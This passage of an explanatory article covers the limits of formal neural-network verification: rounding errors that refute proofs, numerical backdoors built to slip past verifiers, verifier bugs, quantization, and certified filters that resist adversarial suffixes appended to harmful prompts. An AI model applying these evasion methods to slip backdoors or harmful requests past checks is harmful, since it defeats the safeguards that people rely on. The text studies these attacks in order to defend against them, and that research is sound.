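A shield can also fail at the same time as the main controller if both use the same corrupted camera stream, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns. The shield may correctly calculate that an action is safe for the state it has estimated, while the real system is in a different state. An independent sensor can reduce this risk if it doesn't fail under the same conditions.

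## Can a proved property fail when the network is deployed?

A proved property can fail when the network is deployed. Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds almost every result. It may also add numbers in a different order or store the weights with fewer digits. The verifier itself can also have bugs. For ordinary trained networks, rounding seldom seems to matter at the perturbation sizes people care about, but if the network comes from an untrusted source, rounding can make its certificate worthless.

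### When the order of addition changes the answer

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 fits, but 16,777,217 does not, and the computer rounds it down to 16,777,216. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums are 1, but the same thing happens there at 2⁵³.

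Engineers seldom choose the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and then combines the partial results. *TAO* (2025) notes that results can vary with scheduling and with whether several operations are merged into one. Some software libraries always produce the same bits, but they are slower and take more engineering work.

Rounding can also break mathematical facts that a verifier relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that a 32-bit implementation of the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), sometimes falls as x rises, although the exact function never does. Evaluating the implementation only at the two ends of an interval may therefore miss its highest or lowest value there.

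### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to use rounding errors to refute a complete verifier's robustness proofs. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. They then searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image that the network would assign to another class because of rounding errors. They tested five implementations of the same convolution, each of which needed its own search because it rounded differently. The attacker had to choose the images but not alter the network.

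In 2021, Zombori and colleagues altered the network by planting a backdoor that some verifiers missed because of numerical errors in their optimisation solvers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors that respond to the computer running the network instead of the input. A small group of neurons computes a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally. The table shows one such network's accuracy on MNIST, in percent.

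| Software and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11 | 98.11 |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11 | 0.11 |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11 | 98.11 |

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected this backdoor, but six missed a second one, which one of the eight environments activated. All ten missed a backdoor that depended on whether the program used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. They also missed the third of the order-based backdoors, although none of the tested environments activated it.

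Some of these verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval contains the exact result. In the example, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes [16,777,216, 16,777,218], and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves [0, 2], which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. But a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly [1, 1]. If the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting, its output is 0, which is outside the proved interval.

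Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed network. Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. When the order is unpredictable, the verifier has to cover the worst possible order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find.

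### How much does this matter for an ordinary network?

The best evidence comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which attacks a certifier that *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) had proved correct for networks with exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, Murray found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

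Murray then added large constants to one layer and subtracted their effect in the next. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the certifier's Lipschitz constants the same, but the large values cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual radius. On CIFAR-10, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples.

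### The deployed network may not be the verified one

Engineers often quantize a network, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. A proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantized one, because rounding the weights can change the output. Suppose a network outputs class A when 0.44x₁ is greater than 0.36x₂, and class B otherwise. Rounded to one decimal place, both weights become 0.4. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.1, the original network outputs A because 0.44 is greater than 0.396, but the rounded network outputs B because 0.4 is less than 0.44.

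It's safer to quantize first and verify the quantized network. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a way to avoid floating-point error, since sums of whole numbers are the same in any order unless a result is too large to store. A hardware fault or an attack can still change the stored weights. For example, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 3 turns it into −125. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a sound and complete method for proving that a network withstands such changes.

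Errors can also enter when software converts a network into the format a verifier reads. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that an exporter may record only the operations from one run and miss other branches of the program. Two programs may also pad the edges of an image differently. The proof can then be correct for the exported file without guaranteeing that the property holds for the program in use.

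### Bugs in the verifiers

Bugs in a verifier's code, as well as rounding, can produce false proofs. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench showed that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for some networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a library that both tools use, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. The developers have fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence when they share code.

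Tobler and colleagues found a worse failure in an earlier Lipschitz certifier. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves a ReLU network's output essentially unchanged. After enough repetitions, the certifier computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The certifier also certified, at every radius, any input whose class scores were all equal.

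In the 2026 verification competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Agate had 955 such results and nnenum had 58. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a rule, another could "refute" it, and both could be marked correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to break the rule with no tolerance, on a fixed version of the reference software, before it could count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case still depends on the software.

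### Making the proof cover rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as in the interval example. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) recommends this after finding that rounding errors invalidated many implementations of certified radii. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic. But the proof must separately account for rounding in the deployed network.

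When n numbers are added in any order, the total rounding error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative rounding error per addition. This bound can be very loose. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 1/2,048, so for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the bound is 1.5 times that sum, which is too large to be useful.

Murray builds on error analysis of this kind. A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier therefore keeps the exact network's constant L and requires

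margin > L·ε + E,

where L refers to the margin between two classes and E bounds the effect of rounding throughout the neighbourhood. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well gives measurements that can make E smaller.

The table gives the percentage of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. The DeepPoly columns come from the verifier ERAN and cover a smaller set of perturbations, so only changes within each method can be compared.

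| Network | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, 32-bit | 32-bit with measurements | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The DeepPoly figures for 32-bit arithmetic are too favorable, because Murray's version of the test counts only part of the rounding. Neither method loses any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, so one remedy is to run the network at higher precision and keep the allowance for rounding. Murray's certifier takes a few milliseconds per image. The theory has a proof in Rocq, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, and the guarantee depends on the hardware following the standard rounding rules.

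A more direct approach is to translate the network into C and give it to a general software verifier that models floating-point numbers. The proof then covers the program's actual number types and order of operations, though it still depends on the compiler and processor working correctly. Scale is the main obstacle. Murray describes a benchmark for such tools whose largest network has 170,000 parameters. The tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

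### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier is easier to trust if it produces a proof that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of Marabou that does this. The proof is a tree in which each branch fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers showing that no counterexample exists in that case.

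In the earlier branch-and-bound proof of y ≤ 2.5, the leaf for the case where both ReLU inputs are positive would use the equations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = z₁ + z₂.

With multipliers 1, 1 and 1, the checker adds the three constraints, which gives y = 2x₁. That is at most 2, so this case contains no counterexample. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and rule, that the branches cover both signs, and that the arithmetic at every leaf gives a contradiction. These checks don't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers.

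If numerical error has made the proof of a leaf invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning. An SMT solver with exact arithmetic can then try that case again. The proofs can be very large, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by removing intermediate results that the final contradictions don't use. Few verifiers produce proofs, though the competition's organisers hope eventually to require them.

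The proof checker also has to be correct. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version written and proved correct in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. Users then have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into equations, but they no longer have to trust Marabou's search. The checked proof still applies to a network with exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed program needs separate treatment.

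### Verifiers with proofs of their own

Proving the whole verifier correct would remove the need to check each answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as nearly infeasible for mature tools, because they are large and run on several platforms. It is feasible for smaller programs. Tobler and colleagues wrote their Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a language in which a solver checks proofs about the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. Calculating the layers' Lipschitz constants exactly took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's later method takes 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its error.

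*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses Dafny to verify one component of the verifier VeRAPAk, so the rest of the tool remains unproved. In TorchLean, George and colleagues define the network inside the proof assistant Lean and use that definition both to run the network and to check bounds from outside tools. This removes the export step, but the fast GPU routines are still unverified, and their correctness is an explicit assumption in TorchLean.

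### Azkaban and certificates for secret networks

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to show customers that its network is robust while keeping the weights secret. The customers can't rerun the analysis on those weights, so any mistake in the certification method is hard to notice from outside.

These protocols work with whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. To represent fractions, they use fixed-point numbers with limited precision. Suppose a program keeps two decimal places and has to compute this lower bound on a margin:

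(0.45 × 0.19) + (0.45 × 0.19) + (0.45 × 0.19) − 0.26.

Each product is 0.0855, so the exact result is −0.0035 and the bound does not prove the property. If the program rounds each product to 0.09, it gets +0.01 and issues a false certificate. The cryptographic proof can still be valid, because it shows only that the program carried out this faulty calculation.

Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) identify this loss of soundness in earlier protocols. Their system, *Azkaban*, restores soundness with interval operations designed for finite fields, including sums of products and division. These operations follow the same principle as outward rounding. In the example, rounding each product down to 0.08 gives −0.02, which is safe because it is lower than the exact value. Azkaban handles feed-forward and convolutional networks. It is up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier protocol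 for certifying individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment.

Azkaban gives up some speed and compactness for soundness. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes PANDA, a system developed at the same time, which produces proofs faster and makes them much smaller. But PANDA's protection against rounding errors rests on experiments, whereas Azkaban's has a mathematical proof. Azkaban's guarantee covers only the arithmetic of the certificate. If the company runs its network in 32-bit floating point, differences in rounding and order of addition can still change the answers its customers receive.

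## Does a certified component make the whole system correct or secure?

A certified component doesn't by itself make the whole system correct or secure. Its certificate rules out one defined kind of failure in that component, so an attacker can look for others. To draw a conclusion about the system, someone also has to prove that the other parts use the component as intended and check that real conditions stay within the limits the proof assumes.

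### What a robustness certificate leaves out

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it can be high even if the most important cases have no certificates. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 photographs used to test a traffic-sign classifier show stop signs, the classifier could reach a certified accuracy of 95% without a certificate for any stop sign.

A wrong prediction can also be certified. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, every image would get a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, nine-tenths of those certificates are for wrong predictions. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but calculating it requires true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

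Many ordinary changes fall outside the distance measure's limit. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but wherever a white pixel lands on a black one, the value changes by its full range, far more than an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows. Rotation has the same effect, and fog or dirt can change thousands of pixels by large amounts. In text, a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

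A small change to the input can also change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "not safe to eat" reverses the meaning with a single edit. If a certificate guarantees the same label after any single edit, the network must mislabel one of the two phrases.

An ordinary certificate also doesn't cover what happened during training. Suppose someone adds training photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, all labelled as speed limits. The network may learn to classify any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Certificates for clean stop signs can still be correct, because a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than the certified amount.

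Researchers can certify against poisoned data if they include it in the threat model, the description of what an attacker can do. One method splits the training data into 101 parts, trains a separate network on each, and takes a majority vote. If the program assigns each example to a part based only on that example, one added example can affect only one network. When 70 networks vote for "stop sign" and 31 for "speed limit", an attacker who adds 19 examples can at most change the vote to 51 against 50, so the answer stays the same. But each network learns from about 1% of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

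### Do certificates improve security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that a company will read "certified" as "secure" and neglect its other safeguards. An attacker can also use a certificate to learn how far from the input to start searching for a successful attack. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

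The best reply is that a correct certificate covers every attack within its region, including those nobody has invented yet. Earlier defences repeatedly failed against new attacks. Adversarial training with one-step attacks was vulnerable to attacks with several steps, and a later defence, defensive distillation, also failed. Cullen and colleagues accept this point, but argue that the word "guarantee" misleads people who don't know its limits.

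A certificate can also show that an attack didn't change the label, although they argue that it gives no information about whether someone has altered an input. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the system receives an image with a certified radius larger than ε. The original image must lie inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same label. That label may be wrong, but an attack didn't cause the error. If an attack did change the label, the certified radius around the altered image can't be larger than the distance the attacker moved it.

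This argument depends on changes to the input actually staying within the limit ε. Electronics may keep a sensor's noise within a known range, but someone who uploads an image file can choose every pixel. Certificates are therefore more useful against bounded errors than against attackers who can choose their own method. Before relying on a certificate, a security team has to explain what prevents an attacker from submitting an input outside the certified region.

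### The embedding gap

Even without an attacker, proving a property of a network's numerical inputs and outputs may not establish the real-world requirement that the property stands for. The gap between the two is called the embedding gap. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Vehicle* with a simple self-driving car.

The car travels along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each step, a network reads the two latest measurements of the car's distance from the centre line and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and every measurement is within 0.25 metres of the true position.

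The network doesn't receive these measurements in metres. A conversion function first turns each measurement x into (x + 4)/8, so that the range from −4 to 4 becomes the range from 0 to 1. Measurements between −3.25 and 3.25 metres become inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Let u₁ and u₀ be the latest and previous inputs, and c the output. Within those limits, the verifier has to prove

−1.25 < c + 16u₁ − 8u₀ − 4 < 1.25.

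This formula doesn't mention a road or a unit of length. Suppose the deployed program supplies measurements in feet by mistake. A car that is 1 metre, or 3.28 feet, off centre then produces an input of 0.91, as if it were 3.28 metres off centre. That input is outside the range the proof covers. The program could fail similarly if it treated c as the new velocity instead of a change in velocity. In both cases the proof about the network would still be correct, but the car could leave the road.

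Daggitt and colleagues divide the safety proof into three statements:

1. Any controller that obeys a certain rule in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that obeys the corresponding rule in converted numbers also obeys the rule in metres, once the conversion is included.
3. This particular network obeys the rule in converted numbers.

The first statement has a short proof. Let s₁ and s₀ be the latest and previous measurements. The rule in metres is that c + 2s₁ − s₀ must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both measurements are within 3.25 of the centre. If neither the steering nor the wind changed, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last. From positions p₀ and p₁, it would therefore reach 2p₁ − p₀. The controller adds c to this, and a change in the wind adds g:

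next position = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + g = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + g,

where e₁ and e₀ are the measurement errors. The bracket is smaller than 1.25 in size, and the other terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The total is less than 3, so the car stays on the road. The next measurement is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, and the same argument applies at the next step.

A proof assistant handles this kind of reasoning well, but the largest networks that anyone had verified entirely inside one had only a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers handle much larger networks but can't reason about arbitrary surrounding code.

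The specification language Vehicle connects the two. The engineer writes the rule in metres and supplies the conversion. Vehicle converts the rule for Marabou and translates any counterexample back into metres. If Marabou finds none, Vehicle exports the result to the proof assistant Agda, which combines it with the proof about the road. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so Agda rejects the old result if someone retrains the network.

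Users still have to trust parts of this process. Agda relies on Vehicle's report that the network passed, without checking the network proof. Daggitt and colleagues have machine-checked proofs for the translations into training losses and verifier queries, but not for the export to Agda. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The car proof is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of the system has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and engineers show that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. The network's guarantee assumes measurements within 3.25 metres of the centre. The proof about the car shows that if the network's guarantee holds now, the next measurement will also be in that range. The argument is not circular, because each step relies only on earlier ones and the car starts in a safe state.

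The method lets engineers replace the network without redoing the whole proof. They only have to prove that the new network obeys the same rule, because the proof about the road still holds.

No proof about the components can establish assumptions about the outside world. If the measurement error can reach 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, the terms in the proof add up to 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.75, and the car may leave the road. An attacker who can shift the sensor's readings doesn't need to find a weakness in the network. As with shields, an independent sensor helps, because if two readings of the same position differ by more than 0.5 metres, at least one must have an error above 0.25.

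Larger projects combine proofs with other kinds of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables without GPS, in currents that its designers can only partly model. The team verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop. They added simulations, run-time monitoring and a structured argument that links each piece of evidence to a safety goal. Such an argument helps reviewers find missing assumptions, but it's weaker than a single proof that covers the entire vehicle.

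### Rules about things with no formula

The car example works because someone can write down what "on the road" means. Nobody has a formula over pixel values that defines a pedestrian or a cat. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Vehicle hard to apply to language and vision.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network as the definition. Let f be the network that controls a car and g a network trained only to detect stop signs. The rule is

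if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can encode both networks and search for an image x that breaks the rule. Xie and colleagues made modest changes to Marabou to support this. They suggest training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so the two are less likely to share mistakes. Regulators or testing bodies could also supply reference networks.

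Xie and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST digits and on traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. One rule required the main network to recognise a class whenever the reference network did. On MNIST, the verifier ran out of time once and found counterexamples in all the other cases. On traffic signs, it proved the rule for every network, which they attribute to the low resolution. They hadn't trained the networks to obey the rule, so the failures on MNIST aren't surprising.

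The rule applies to every possible arrangement of pixels, so many counterexamples may look like noise. To exclude these, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical images. The rule then applies only to images that the autoencoder reconstructs accurately. This makes counterexamples more informative, but the guarantee then depends on how well a second network identifies typical images.

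A reference network makes the definition explicit and lets people test it separately, but it doesn't make the definition correct. If g misses a stop sign covered in graffiti, the rule allows f to drive past it. The proof shows only that f agrees with g wherever the rule applies, so someone still has to measure how often g is right on real photographs.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which would extend this kind of reasoning to powerful general-purpose AI. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

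Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a programme with an initial budget of £59 million at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a proof that the action was safe enough. The programme also funds work on the underlying mathematics, including research by three of the people who developed Quantitative Linear Logic, as Capucci and colleagues acknowledge.

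Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. The car proof needs one limit on the wind and one on the sensor, but nobody has comparable limits for how people will respond to an AI system's advice, or for everything a new molecule might do in the body. Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes every possibility that matters. The car proof, for example, covers every change in wind speed up to 1. But including more possibilities makes a proof harder. If the wind could change by 2 per step, the terms would add up to 4, and the proof would fail on a road that extends 3 metres to each side.

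Writing the specification is just as difficult. "Do not harm anyone" has no formula, and a reference network for harm would make mistakes. Those mistakes matter more when a capable AI system searches for actions that pass the test, because it may find the cases the network gets wrong. Supporters suggest starting with limited tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have models and measurable safety limits.

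A third objection, that people could never write enough proofs, has become much weaker because AI systems now write them. Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is now specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. In one case they discuss, an engineer at Anthropic asked an AI model to formalise a software library and received 16 fixes for bugs and timing errors. They consider this a success at finding bugs, but think it doesn't show that the library is correct.

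The recent progress therefore supports only part of the proposal. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, and it may be possible to build an adequate model of a grid or a factory. The critics currently have the stronger case about an assistant that can talk to anyone about anything. The largest controlled system in the closed-loop proofs described earlier was a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

### Guarantees for language models

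Verifiers are far from proving that a large language model obeys a rule such as "never explain how to make a weapon". The rule has no formula, and the transformers in the 2026 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The available guarantees concern the model's output format, the filters around it, its average behaviour or individual answers that another program can check.

Format is the easiest of these to guarantee. At each step of generation, a program can remove every token that would break a given grammar, so a finished answer is always valid, as a database entry for instance. This works like the output layers described earlier and has the same weakness, since a valid entry can still contain a dangerous dose of a medicine.

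Filters can be certified against specific kinds of tampering. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request, but an attacker adds up to 20 meaningless tokens to the end to get past it. A method called erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and again with the last 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens removed. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these 21 versions is the original request, which the filter already flags, so the attack must fail.

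This guarantee doesn't cover a rewording, or a harmful request that the filter misses even without added tokens. The method also needs much more computation when the attacker has more freedom. If up to three added tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the program would have to check 166,751 versions. Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

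Statistical guarantees apply to models of any size. If a model follows a rule on all of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a million such prompts a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The guarantee also doesn't apply when someone searches for prompts that make the model fail.

Guarantees are strongest when a small program can check the answer. A proof checker can check a formal proof from a language model just as it checks one from a verifier, without assuming anything about how the model works. If the checker is correct, it won't accept a proof of a false statement, so the model's errors only waste computing time.

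### Proofs for the software around a network

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem used this approach to verify conventional software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many automatically generated inputs and look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each test became a statement that the program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

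The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs cover compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

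The guarantee depends on a model of the computer that describes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The model doesn't cover libraries that load while the program runs, or faulty hardware. The guarantee applies only to 239 entry points, so other functions in the same libraries may still have bugs.

Other groups are extending the method to more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor, the type found in most servers. But neural networks often run on graphics processors, which run thousands of threads at once, and a model of a single-threaded RISC-V program doesn't describe this parallel execution.

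"Does not crash" is also a much weaker property than "gives the right answer". An image library that turned every photograph black could still satisfy the first. Anthropic's project proved a stronger property in one case, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows its published standard. But most software has no such standard. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

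Even writing a correct formal description can be hard. Claude produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal version of Python's rules. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results matched the standard interpreter's on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining programs, roughly 850, were known edge cases.

Proofs like these can remove one route of attack on a system that contains a neural network. Many image classifiers use a library to decode each file before the network processes it. If that decoder is proven memory-safe, a malicious file can't exploit a memory error in it to take over the computer. An attacker can still supply a file that decodes correctly into a picture of a stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit sign.
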